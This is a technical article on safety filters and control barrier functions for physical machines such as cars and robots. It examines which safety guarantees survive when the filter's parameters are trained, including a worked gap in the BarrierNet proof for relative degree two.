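# Safety guarantees when safeguards have trainable parameters

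## Safety filters, barrier functions and what a guarantee says

A safety filter sits between a controller, also called the policy, and the machine it steers. Many times a second, the policy proposes an action, such as a steering angle, a braking force or a motor torque. The filter checks each action against a model of the machine and either passes it on or replaces it with a safer one. Filters have become popular partly because so many policies are now trained with machine learning. A neural network may drive well on average and still do something disastrous in a situation its training never covered, and it is hard to prove anything about a large network. A filter is small enough to prove things about, and those proofs hold whatever policy it is used with.

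Traditionally, an engineer chooses the filter's parameters by hand and keeps them fixed. In newer designs, a training algorithm adjusts them, often together with the policy. Whether the proof still holds after they change depends on its assumptions.

### The system, the safe set and the barrier

Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose motion follows the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

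Here x is the state (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the action. The function f describes what the machine does without any action, and g describes how the action affects it. "Affine" means that u enters linearly, so doubling the action doubles its effect. This will turn the safety condition into a linear inequality in u, which a computer can handle very fast.

The system must always stay inside the safe set, which engineers write as the states with h(x) ≥ 0, for a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The set must exclude collisions and also any state from which a collision is unavoidable. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes the largest possible safe set for a model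 car on a race track, and this set shrinks inward from the track's edge as the speed rises.

The property to prove is forward invariance: a system that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found a test for it that looks only at the boundary. The set is invariant if h is not falling wherever h = 0. A filter built on that test alone would do nothing until the last moment and then switch abruptly. Some later methods demanded dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, which is safe but very restrictive, since h may then never fall at all. A car under such a rule could back away from the car in front but never close up on it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace how the modern condition grew out of these attempts:

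dh/dt ≥ −p·h, with p > 0.

Far inside the set, h is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it must not fall at all. The number p is the rate coefficient, and h is a control barrier function if in every state some permitted action satisfies the inequality. The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of p·h, and the linear form is a common choice. The condition works because the inequality implies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−pt), so h never drops below zero if it doesn't start below zero.

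### The invariance theorem and its premises

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proved that the safe set is forward invariant if a controller picks an action that satisfies the inequality in every state. Most later filters rest on this result.

1. The dynamics are correct. The f and g in the filter describe the actual machine, with its actual load and tyres. As Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out, the model is rarely exact. Robust versions of the theorem add a margin for model error, and the premise then becomes that the error stays within the margin.

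2. The function h is valid. Every state with h ≥ 0 really is acceptable, h has a continuous derivative, and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary. The 2019 survey notes that the 2016 paper did not state the gradient condition, although the proof needs it. To see why, take a point that must stay at x ≥ 0 and moves left at constant speed, and choose h = x³. At x = 0 the derivative of h is zero, so the point passes Nagumo's test and leaves the set anyway.

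3. The system starts safe, with h ≥ 0. There is some comfort for systems that a gust of wind pushes out: if the inequality also holds in a region around the safe set, they drift back towards it.

4. A permitted action exists in every state. "Permitted" means within what the motors and brakes can deliver, and actuator limits can make this premise false.

5. The controller is regular enough. The usual requirement is Lipschitz continuity: a small change in the state causes at most a proportionally small change in the action. Without it the equation of motion may have no unique solution, and the theorem does not apply. In 2016 Ames and colleagues proved this regularity for their optimization-based controller under stated conditions, but wrote that they could not assure it once limits on the action joined the constraints.

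6. Time is continuous. The inequality holds at every instant, whereas a computer recalculates the action at intervals and holds it constant in between.

Ames and colleagues also prove a converse for closed and bounded safe sets whose h meets the gradient condition. If some controller keeps the system inside such a set, then h is a control barrier function on that set for some choice of the increasing function. In principle, then, requiring a barrier function doesn't rule out any such set that a controller can keep safe. In practice the designer picks one function, often by setting a single number p, and the converse doesn't guarantee that this choice is a good one. Much of the over-caution that people complain about in barrier-function filters comes from this choice.

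### From the inequality to a filter

The standard construction is a quadratic program, the minimization of a quadratic cost under linear constraints. Given the policy's proposal u_prop, the filter solves

minimize ‖u − u_prop‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −p·h(x).

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt, written out with the chain rule. The current state is known, so everything in the constraint except u is a number. The filter leaves the proposal unchanged if it satisfies the inequality and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, the filter doesn't need a solver. It can use the closed formula that Wang and colleagues give, which shifts the proposal in the direction that raises dh/dt fastest, and only as far as needed for the inequality to hold with equality. Programs of this kind take little compute. According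 to the 2016 paper, controllers of the same form have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

Finding a valid h takes the most work. For systems with few state variables, numerical methods can compute the largest safe set on a grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. An engineer can instead write a barrier function by hand, which takes less computation but usually describes a smaller set.

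A predictive safety filter does not need an explicit description of a large safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that plans a fixed number of steps ahead each time the policy proposes an action. The plan must satisfy every constraint and end in a small terminal set, where a simple backup controller is known to keep the system safe. The filter chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed one, applies that action, and plans again at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last good one and then switches to the backup controller. In the simple version, the guarantee requires a perfect model. The full version tightens the constraints to allow for model error and guarantees safety with a chosen probability. Planning takes computing time during operation, since for nonlinear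 machines each plan requires solving a nonconvex problem, which solvers cannot always do reliably.

A shield does the same job for systems described by discrete states, such as a robot on a grid of cells. Its specification is a formula in temporal logic, a language for rules about sequences of events ("never enter the crossing while the light is red"). An algorithm uses the formula and a model of the environment to work out which actions to block in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from trial, error and reward. The shield there depends on the specification, the model and the observed inputs and outputs, not on the learner's inner workings. Somebody must supply the model, which still limits wider use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to make this easier with a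 software library and ready-made models for a family of grid worlds. The model must also be accurate, a counterpart to the first premise of the barrier theorem, because a shield built on a wrong model can let a dangerous action through.

### One car behind another

Two cars in a single lane are enough to try most of this out. The rear car has speed v, its action u is its acceleration in m/s², and the front car has speed v_lead. A rule of thumb that Ames and colleagues used in 2016 for cruise control asks for a distance of "half the speedometer": the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. One metre per second is 3.6 km/h, so the rule asks for 1.8 metres per m/s of speed, and

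h = gap − 1.8·v.

The gap changes at the rate v_lead − v, and v changes at the rate u. Therefore dh/dt = v_lead − v − 1.8·u. Putting this into dh/dt ≥ −p·h and rearranging gives

1.8·u ≤ v_lead − v + p·h.

The signs make sense because the faster the rear car is closing in, the less it may accelerate. The inequality is worth deriving afresh because *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), an influential preprint on trainable filters, prints it with the two speeds swapped. *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the same h, but its car model includes drag and a gain on the input, so its filter's limit on u has a different form.

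Now take a gap of 40 m, v = 20 m/s and v_lead = 16 m/s. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4, and the rear car is closing in at 4 m/s. With p = 1 the inequality reads 1.8·u ≤ −4 + 4, so u ≤ 0: the car may hold its speed for the moment but not accelerate. With p = 0.1 it reads 1.8·u ≤ −4 + 0.4, so u ≤ −2, and the car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder. (The swapped version, with p = 1, would allow it to accelerate at 4.4 m/s².)

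Both settings are safe under the theorem's premises. If the policy keeps commanding more speed, both eventually leave the car at 16 m/s with a gap of 28.8 m. They differ in when the car starts to slow. At these speeds, the filter prevents the car from holding 20 m/s once p·h drops below 4, which happens at a gap of 40 m for p = 1 and 76 m for p = 0.1. The car brakes hard in the second case because it reaches 40 m going much faster than that filter would have allowed.

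With a very large p, the car would coast until h reached zero and then suddenly need 2.2 m/s² of braking. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms. A steep setting lets the system approach the boundary quickly and may then require more force than the system can produce, while a shallow one keeps a robot away from obstacles it could safely pass.

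### Why designers want to train the filter

Xiao and colleagues call barrier functions "usually overly conservative", and the 76-metre gap is an example. One value of p has to serve every situation, so a careful engineer sets it for the worst one. Some evidence suggests that letting it vary helps. In the simulations of *TTCBF* (2026), a filter that adjusted one coefficient during operation tracked the desired speed better, and with less control effort, than filters with the coefficient fixed at any of the tested settings, and there were no collisions with either kind. The runs lasted only eight seconds and the adjustment was not learned through training, so the result shows only that there is room to improve on a fixed coefficient.

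Designers usually improve the controller's performance by gradient descent. The designer defines a loss, a number that measures how badly the controller did, for instance the squared difference between its actions and those of an expert driver. The algorithm computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every adjustable parameter, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each update is θ ← θ − γ·∇loss, where θ stands for the parameters and γ for the step size. The parameters can include the weights of the policy's network and numbers inside the filter, such as p. In its basic form, the update contains no term for any of the six premises. If a parameter value that violates one of them also lowers the loss, gradient descent will move towards that value.

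A safety guarantee of this sort is a theorem that the system stays in the safe set if certain premises hold. Training that adjusts only the filter's parameters cannot affect some of these premises. Changing p affects neither the brakes nor the accuracy of the model of them. Training can affect other premises, though. Suppose it raises the headway factor in the example from 1.8 to 2.1. Then h = 40 − 42 = −2, and a car that was inside the safe set is now outside it without having moved, so the premise that the car starts in the safe set no longer holds. For any trainable filter, we need to find out which premises its adjustable parameters can change.

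## Four ways a guarantee can survive training

Papers on trainable filters use "guaranteed" for at least four different claims. Let θ be all the filter's trainable parameters, and let Safe(θ) be the statement that a system starting anywhere in the safe set stays there at all later times, whatever the policy proposes. The claims differ in which values of θ they cover and in how certain they are.

- Every value: for all θ in Θ, Safe(θ). Here Θ contains every value that training can produce.
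- A certified region: for all θ in T, Safe(θ). Here T is a smaller set of values, for which someone has computed a proof.
- One value, checked after training: Safe(θ*), where θ* is the value at which training stopped.
- A stated probability: with parameters θ*, a specified failure has probability at most δ.

### What one more gradient step costs

Under the every-value claim, a further step costs nothing, because the designer proved the theorem for all of Θ in advance. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give a clean example for linear systems that move in discrete steps k. Their filter enforces

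h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − s)·h(x(k)), with 0 < s ≤ 1.

With s = 0.05, the machine may lose at most 5% of its safety margin per step. The construction starts from a convex set Ω within which the actuators can keep the state. If x lies on the edge of a copy of Ω scaled by the factor γ, then the safety margin h(x) is 1 − γ. Because the system is linear, the actuators can also keep the state within each smaller copy. If action u keeps state z inside Ω, then action γu keeps state γz inside the scaled copy. So in every safe state some permitted action stops h from falling, and that action satisfies the inequality for every allowed s. Bosch researchers tuned s by hand on an electric motor, but the proof would also hold if gradient descent tuned it.

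Training must still keep s between 0 and 1, and an ordinary update could move it to 1.2. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) describes two remedies for the related problem of keeping a controller stable: constrain the optimization, or search freely within a class of controllers that are all stable. For s, the second remedy could be as simple as setting s = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which lies between 0 and 1 for every real θ. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) constrains the optimization. Each update can shrink a parameter's distance from the forbidden values by at most a fixed fraction, much as a barrier function limits the state. A soft penalty in the loss is weaker, and in a regression test in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025),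 it failed to guarantee that the trained function met its constraint.

With a certified region T, the designer checks after each training step whether the new value is still in T and, if it isn't, moves it to the nearest point that is. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define such regions for a network's average score on earlier data. This property differs from invariance, but it must also hold for every value in the region. A region that contains only the current value is valid but useless, because it allows no learning. If the designer wants to keep a value outside T, they need a new proof.

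A check of one parameter value has to be redone from scratch after any training step. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train the constraint matrices of a quadratic program directly, without deriving them from a model. After training, a second optimization searches all safe states and all proposals for the worst next state. Solving this optimization exactly is hard, so they propose computing a lower bound. The filter is safe if that bound is not negative.

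The check requires the true linear dynamics, even though training doesn't. It also assumes that the filter's solver runs to convergence, although about ten iterations were enough in training. It covers only states in which the trained program has a solution, so feasibility requires a separate check. In simulation, the trained filter had no violations in any tested condition, but these results are violation rates rather than computed certificates.

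Conformal calibration is the usual tool for a guarantee with a stated probability. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, apply it to filters that give each proposed action a danger score and refuse the action if the score reaches a threshold. They scored 598 unsafe actions held out of training and, for δ = 0.02, set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that the filter allows it is at most 11/599, or about 1.8%.

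This works for any score, even a poor one, that the designer fixed before seeing the calibration data. A gradient step changes the score, so the designer must compute a new threshold using unsafe actions that did not influence training. The bound also covers only a single action. Adding 2% for each of the 60 actions in an episode gives 120%, which is not a useful bound because no probability exceeds 100%.

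### Where a trainable parameter can sit

The invariance theorem has six premises: correct dynamics, a valid h, a safe start, a permitted action in every state, a regular controller and continuous time. Training can break different premises depending on where the trainable parameter is in the filter.

Trainable parameters are safest in the reference action, which the policy proposes. This action appears in the quadratic program's objective but not in its constraint, so changes to the policy can affect only the controller's regularity. In tests at successive stages of training, *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) found that roughly two thirds of a policy's proposed accelerations broke the limit, but every acceleration the system applied met it to numerical tolerance.

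Cost weights are nearly as harmless. They replace the plain squared distance from the proposal with a weighted one, (u − u_prop)ᵀG(u − u_prop), so that the filter might, for example, prefer steering to braking. Write a for g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), the effect of the action on h, and η for the value of dh/dt + p·h under the proposal. If η is negative, the closed formula in Chen and colleagues adds this correction to the proposal:

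−η · G⁻¹a / (aᵀG⁻¹a).

Multiplying the correction by aᵀ gives its effect on dh/dt, which is −η. The weights cancel, so the inequality holds with equality for any positive definite G. If G stops being positive definite during training, the program may no longer have a unique solution, and the controller may lose its regularity.

The rate coefficient is part of the constraint. BarrierNet trains coefficients of this kind, and Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, let a neural network choose the coefficient separately in each state. They prove invariance if the rate term is zero wherever h = 0, varies with h in a Lipschitz way, and leaves at least one permitted action in every state. These conditions don't require the coefficient to be positive. A negative one would force h to keep rising, which is safe but impossible at a point where h has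 its maximum. So the main risk in training this parameter is that some state will have no permitted action. Training can also make p too large for the continuous-time assumption to hold, because s in the discrete filter is roughly p times the step length and must not exceed 1.

Training h can affect whether h is valid, whether the system starts in the safe set and whether a permitted action exists. The general formulation in Chen and colleagues therefore allows only functions h that describe the same safe set, and their algorithm keeps h fixed. Multiplying h by a positive trainable function would meet the general formulation's condition, because it doesn't move the boundary of the safe set.

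Freely trained constraint matrices are harder to analyse. In an ordinary filter, the constraint matrices combine the dynamics, h and the rate coefficient. After training, they need not correspond to a barrier condition for any h, so there may be no separate premises to check. The designer has to verify the filter as a whole, as Yin and colleagues propose.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics are correct, but a trainable dynamics model may not be. Robust versions of the theorem require a margin that covers the trained model's largest error. Mootz and colleagues cite such a result for models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers, where the margin must be proportional to the largest error in the learned dynamics. Training usually lowers the average error but can raise the largest error, so each update needs a new bound on the largest error.

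Finally, the guarantee can fail in the solver, which may return an action that violates the inequality if it stops early. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with a layer that computes a finite list of candidate actions and picks one that satisfies all the constraints. The layer's output can jump as the state changes, so they prove invariance for a broader notion of solution that allows such jumps. Wabersich and colleagues also tried a neural network that approximates h to save computing time. If its error is at most ε, the guarantee weakens from staying inside Ω to converging to a neighbourhood of Ω of size ε.

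### When the learned safe set includes the obstacle

Suppose we add a trainable offset c to the car-following example, so that h = gap − 1.8·v + c, and train c with a loss that measures only how well the car holds 20 m/s. Raising c loosens the filter's limit, 1.8·u ≤ v_lead − v + p·h, so gradient descent raises c whenever the filter slows the car down.

If training reaches c = 40, with p = 1 and the front car at 16 m/s, the rear car may hold its speed as long as h ≥ 4. That now means gap − 36 + 40 ≥ 4, or gap ≥ 0, so the filter does nothing until the cars touch. A rear car that starts 40 m behind hits the front car ten seconds later at a relative speed of 4 m/s, with h still at 4.

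The theorem about h remains true. The function is smooth, its gradient is never zero, the car started with h ≥ 0, and h never became negative. But the set of states with h ≥ 0 now includes collisions. The validity premise also required every state in that set to be acceptable, which the formula for h cannot establish.

*SafeSpace* (2026) keeps the two matters apart by using two sets. The problem's requirements determine a constraint set S, and h describes a set C. The set C counts as safe only if some controller can keep the system in C and C lies inside S. With a trainable h, C becomes C_θ and moves during training, while S stays put. This gives two different guarantees:

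- For a learned set: for all starting states in C_θ and all later times t, x(t) is in C_θ.
- For a fixed specification: the same, and C_θ lies inside S.

A proof that the first statement holds for every value of θ remains valid after any number of gradient steps, but those steps can make the second statement false. After each step that moves the boundary of C_θ, the designer has to check again that C_θ lies inside S, unless the parameterization ensures this.

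Someone other than the training algorithm should define S. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on motor racing, counts leaving the track or touching another car as failure, and treats these conditions as part of a "social contract" between the operator, the public and policymakers.

For some tasks, though, nobody can write S down. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted a robot arm to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. They had people label camera images as failures or not and trained a classifier on the labels. A proof that the robot avoids the classifier's failure set would not rule out failures that the classifier misses.

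Learned specifications can be far from the true ones. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) describes an attempt to recover a position limit for a simulated walking robot from demonstrations. The true limit was −3.0, but one method estimated −2.05 and another −3.99. Since the errors lie on opposite sides, one of the two estimates must allow the robot into unsafe positions, and even a flawless barrier function built on that estimate would allow them too.

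### When the machine never moves

Training can also make a safeguard too cautious. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at speed u, and h is its distance from the wall. The barrier condition is then u ≤ p·h. If training lowers p to 0.001, a robot 4 m from the wall can approach at no more than 4 mm per second. That is too slow to be useful, even though every premise of the theorem holds.

A loss that penalizes violations heavily and delay very little can produce such a filter. Yin and colleagues guard against this by adding a penalty for changing the proposal and a bonus for leaving it almost unchanged.

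A filter can also satisfy a probability bound by refusing everything, since it then never accepts an unsafe action. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters, all calibrated to the same 2% level, for a ball that a planner steers through a maze with one movable block. In episodes where the goal was reachable, the planner got stuck 61% and 68% of the time with two of the filters and reached the goal only 39% and 32% of the time. With the third filter, it got stuck 22% of the time and reached the goal 72% of the time, as often as with no filter.

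The first two filters used a compressed version of the camera image that kept little or no information about the block, so they had to reject many safe actions to catch enough of the unsafe ones. Wall contacts were more common with the third filter, occurring in 6% of episodes compared with 1% or less for the first two, but the figure without a filter was 37%.

A filter can also leave a machine stuck without being cautious everywhere. The policy pushes the machine towards the target, the filter pushes it away from an obstacle, and the two cancel at some point on the obstacle's edge. In a simulation with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues found three such points that attracted nearby trajectories. They then trained the policy, the cost weights and the rate coefficient with a loss that measured distance from the target. Afterwards, every sampled trajectory reached the target. The training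 kept h fixed, so it made the filter more useful without changing the specification.

A guarantee can also cover usefulness. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) defines one under which the filter may override a proposal only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. A proof of safety doesn't imply this property, so a designer who wants both guarantees has to prove this one separately.

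### The strongest claim for each position

The table gives the strongest claim these methods support for each position. Where it lists a single value, a certified region could replace that value if the verification method can handle a range of parameters at once.

| Trainable part | Premises at risk | Strongest claim | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference action | Regularity | Every value | Policy is Lipschitz continuous |
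| Cost weights | Regularity | Every value | G stays positive definite |
| Rate coefficient | Permitted action, continuous time | Every value | A permitted action exists for every allowed coefficient |
| h, same safe set | Permitted action | Every value | A permitted action exists for every version of h |
| h, movable boundary | Valid h, safe start, permitted action | One value, or a stated probability | C_θ lies inside the fixed S, or calibration data carry reliable labels |
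| Constraint matrices | Dynamics, valid h, permitted action | One value | True dynamics known, solver converges |
| Dynamics model | Dynamics | One value | Margin covers the largest model error |
| Solver | Applied action satisfies the inequality | Every value if the layer ensures this by construction, otherwise one value | A permitted action exists in every state |

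## Barrier functions with trainable coefficients

BarrierNet, proposed by Xiao, Hasani and colleagues in 2021, lets a neural network set the rate coefficients of a barrier condition. The barrier function h stays as the engineer wrote it, so training cannot move the boundary of the safe set. A short proof shows that the network's choice of coefficients cannot make some systems unsafe, but for other systems the published proof has a gap, and a filter built as in the paper's experiments could let a machine hit an obstacle.

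### When the action appears only in the second derivative

The car-following function h = gap − 1.8·v contains the car's speed, so its first derivative contains the acceleration u, which the filter can change. Many safety rules involve only positions. If the gap must be at least 5 m, then h = gap − 5. Its first derivative, v_lead − v, doesn't contain u, but its second derivative does. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the action appears, which is two here. A filter can't use the ordinary barrier condition in this case, because no choice of u affects whether the condition holds at that moment.

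Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, dealt with this by building a chain of functions. The chain starts with ψ_0 = h, and each later function is

ψ_i = dψ_{i−1}/dt + α_i(ψ_{i−1}),

where α_i is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If the relative degree is m, then ψ_m is the first function in the chain that contains u, and the filter enforces ψ_m ≥ 0. That stops ψ_{m−1} from falling below zero, which stops ψ_{m−2} from doing so, and so on down to h. The system has to start with all of ψ_0 to ψ_{m−1} at or above zero.

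For relative degree two and linear functions, the chain is

ψ_1 = dh/dt + p_1·h and ψ_2 = dψ_1/dt + p_2·ψ_1.

The condition ψ_1 ≥ 0 means that the closing speed may be at most p_1 times the remaining distance. Suppose the front car holds its speed, the rear car is closing at 4 m/s, and both coefficients are 1. With h = 20 m, ψ_1 is 16 and the filter requires u ≤ 12, which does not restrict an ordinary car. With h = 4 m, ψ_1 is zero and the filter requires u ≤ −4, so the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder.

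### The filter as the last layer

BarrierNet makes each coefficient an output of the network:

ψ_i = dψ_{i−1}/dt + p_i(z)·α_i(ψ_{i−1}).

Here z is the network's input, such as the state, a laser scan or a camera image. Four things happen at every time step.

1. Ordinary network layers read z. They output positive coefficients p_1 to p_m, along with a matrix H and a vector F for the cost.
2. The last layer combines the coefficients with the current state and the dynamics to write out the constraint ψ_m ≥ 0, which is linear in u.
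3. It minimizes ½uᵀHu + Fᵀu under this constraint and the actuator limits.
4. The machine applies the solution.

Without constraints, the solution would be u = −H⁻¹F, so F plays the role of the policy's proposal. The policy and filter now form a single network, which the designers train to imitate an expert controller, often one too slow to run on the machine. The gradient passes back through the quadratic program using its optimality conditions, so each training step can change the proposal, the cost weights and the rate coefficients together.

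The network learns from the expert where a close approach is fine, and it can set a high coefficient there and a low one elsewhere.

### What the proof of Theorem 8 assumes

Theorem 8 of the BarrierNet preprint states that a system controlled by this layer is safe, meaning that h never drops below zero. The argument is that each p_i is positive, so p_i·α_i is still an increasing function that is zero at zero. The trained chain then looks like a chain of the 2019 kind, so the 2019 theorem applies. Under that theorem, any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the last constraint keeps all the earlier functions in the chain at or above zero, provided they start there.

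The network's weights do not affect the dynamics or h, but a permitted action may not exist. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras warn in a later tutorial, *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*, that limits on the action can easily leave the quadratic program without a solution.

Training also affects which starting states have a guarantee, even though the specification h ≥ 0 is fixed. For relative degree two, the system must start with ψ_1 ≥ 0, and ψ_1 contains p_1. For a robot 4 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 5 m/s, a network output of p_1 = 2 gives ψ_1 = 3, so the theorem covers this start. If the network outputs p_1 = 1, then ψ_1 = −1 and the theorem does not cover it.

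The problem is in the step that applies the 2019 theorem. The theorem's functions α_i are fixed, but p_i(z)·α_i is fixed only while the input z is constant, and z changes as the machine moves. Whether this matters depends on the relative degree.

### Relative degree one: any bounded coefficient is safe

With relative degree one, the filter enforces dh/dt ≥ −p(t)·h, where p(t) is whatever the network outputs at time t. Let P(t) be the integral of p from 0 to t, and multiply h by e^{P(t)}. By the product rule, the derivative of the result is

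e^{P(t)}·(dh/dt + p(t)·h),

and the filter keeps the bracket at or above zero. So e^{P(t)}·h(t) never falls below its starting value h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^{−P(t)}.

If h starts positive, it stays positive. If it starts at zero, it doesn't go negative.

This proof does not use the derivative of p, so the coefficient may change quickly or even jump, as long as the equation of motion still has a solution. A bound on p keeps P(t) finite, so h cannot reach zero in finite time if it starts positive. Suppose the network in the car-following example switches between p = 1 and p = 0.1 every second. After ten seconds, P is 5.5, and for a car that started with h = 4 m, h is still at least 4·e^{−5.5} m, or about 1.6 cm.

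The network may misread a camera image and output a bad coefficient, which may make the car drive clumsily, but h stays at or above zero if the filter computes h and its derivative from correct measurements. This every-value guarantee covers all weights that give a positive, bounded output, if the other premises hold.

### Relative degree two: the missing derivative

Now differentiate ψ_1 = dh/dt + p_1·h. Since p_1 changes with time, the product rule gives three terms:

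dψ_1/dt = d²h/dt² + p_1·(dh/dt) + (dp_1/dt)·h.

The BarrierNet experiments set dp_1/dt to zero, which removes the last term. The filter then enforces

d²h/dt² + p_1·(dh/dt) + p_2·ψ_1 ≥ 0.

If p_1 really is constant, the two conditions are the same. If p_1 falls, they can differ by a great deal.

A robot that is 1 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 5 m/s has h = 1 m and dh/dt = −5 m/s. If p_2 = 1 and p_1 starts at 5, then ψ_1 = −5 + 5 = 0, so this start is permitted. If p_1 stayed at 5, the filter would require a deceleration of 25 m/s², and the distance would shrink as e^{−5t} without reaching zero.

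Suppose instead that p_1 drops almost at once to nearly zero, perhaps because something in the image has changed. The simplified constraint becomes d²h/dt² ≥ −dh/dt, so the filter now asks for only 5 m/s². A robot that brakes exactly as hard as this has the speed 5·e^{−t} and the distance

h(t) = 1 − 5·(1 − e^{−t}).

This reaches zero after about 0.22 seconds, when e^{−t} = 0.8 and the robot is still moving at 4 m/s. The robot then leaves the safe set, even though every action satisfied the constraint in the program and both coefficients stayed positive throughout.

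This failure is easy to overlook because, in a filter of relative degree one, a lower coefficient is the cautious setting. In the simplified condition, p_1 multiplies dh/dt, which is negative during an approach, so lowering p_1 can remove the requirement to brake. The missing term, (dp_1/dt)·h, would have restored that requirement. If p_1 falls from 5 to 0 in a hundredth of a second, this term is about −500 at the start, and the full condition requires the robot to stop almost instantly.

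No robot can do that, and 25 m/s² is already more than ordinary car brakes can deliver. But the failure can also occur when the required braking is ordinary. Suppose a car is 10 m from the boundary, again at 5 m/s, with p_1 = 0.5 and p_2 = 0.4. If p_1 stays constant, the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and the car stays safe. If p_1 drops to nearly zero, the simplified filter requires 2 m/s² at first and less as the car slows, and the car crosses the boundary at 1 m/s after about four seconds.

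With the full condition, the designer could also have calculated how fast p_1 may fall. At the starting point, the condition requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² plus 10 times the rate at which p_1 is falling. If the brakes can deliver up to 6 m/s², p_1 can fall by at most 0.35 per second at that moment.

Leaving out the term is harmless if p_1 never falls. The simplified filter guarantees only that

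dψ_1/dt ≥ −p_2·ψ_1 + (dp_1/dt)·h,

and while h is positive and p_1 is constant or rising, the last term cannot push ψ_1 below zero. Only a falling p_1 can.

The program holds the coefficient p_1 constant during each time step, so its derivative is zero within a step and the simplification is valid there. But p_1 jumps between steps, and ψ_1 jumps with it. In the first example, ψ_1 goes from 0 to nearly −5 without the robot moving. The theorem would apply to the next step only if that step began with ψ_1 ≥ 0, and it doesn't.

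### Designs that keep the term or avoid it

Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020) handled changing coefficients correctly the year before BarrierNet, in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems*. They wanted a filter that could adapt to changes such as rain weakening a car's brakes. They treated each inner coefficient as an extra state with its own equation of motion, for instance dp_1/dt = ν_1, and let the quadratic program choose ν_1 together with the action u. The term ν_1·α_1(h) stays in the constraint, so the program can lower p_1 only if the other terms compensate. Further barrier conditions keep the coefficients from going negative. Their proof that h stays at or above zero covers coefficients that change with time.

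Someone has to design those extra equations, and BarrierNet presents doing without them as an advantage. But omitting them also removes the part of the construction that tracked dp_1/dt.

*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) gives the general rule that, for relative degree r, the constraint requires r − k derivatives of the k-th coefficient. The outermost coefficient (k = r) therefore requires none. With relative degree one it is the only coefficient, which agrees with the proof above. Parwana and Panagou too treat the coefficients as states, and their formula for relative degree two includes the derivative of p_1. Their method adjusts the coefficients while the system runs, using rules that the designer supplies, and projects each adjustment onto a set that keeps several barrier constraints compatible.

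A trained network could also include the term. If p_1 is a differentiable function of the state alone, the chain rule gives dp_1/dt = ∇p_1·(f + g·u). This is linear in u, so the problem remains a quadratic program. However, including the term changes how strongly the action affects the constraint. For some p_1 the coefficient of u could vanish, so the designer would have to check for that.

A camera image is harder to handle because the derivative of p_1 then depends on how fast the image is changing, which the filter would need to model. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) requires each p_i to be continuously differentiable, but it groups the remaining terms of the constraint under a single symbol and never writes out dp_1/dt. Differentiability ensures that the network responds smoothly to its input,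 but it doesn't put the derivative into the program or stop the input from changing abruptly when a parked car comes into view.

Their plots show that, in two separately trained models, the coefficients p_1 and p_2 changed as the car approached an obstacle, when the barrier mattered most. They recovered once the car had passed.

*Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by keeping the coefficients constant during each run, so their derivatives really are zero. A network sets them once, from the obstacle's position, size and orientation and the robot's initial state. The network's design also puts a lower bound on each coefficient. For p_1, the bound is the larger of −(dh/dt)/h at the start and a small positive number. A robot that starts 1 m from an obstacle and approaches it at 5 m/s therefore gets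 p_1 ≥ 5, which makes ψ_1 ≥ 0 at the start.

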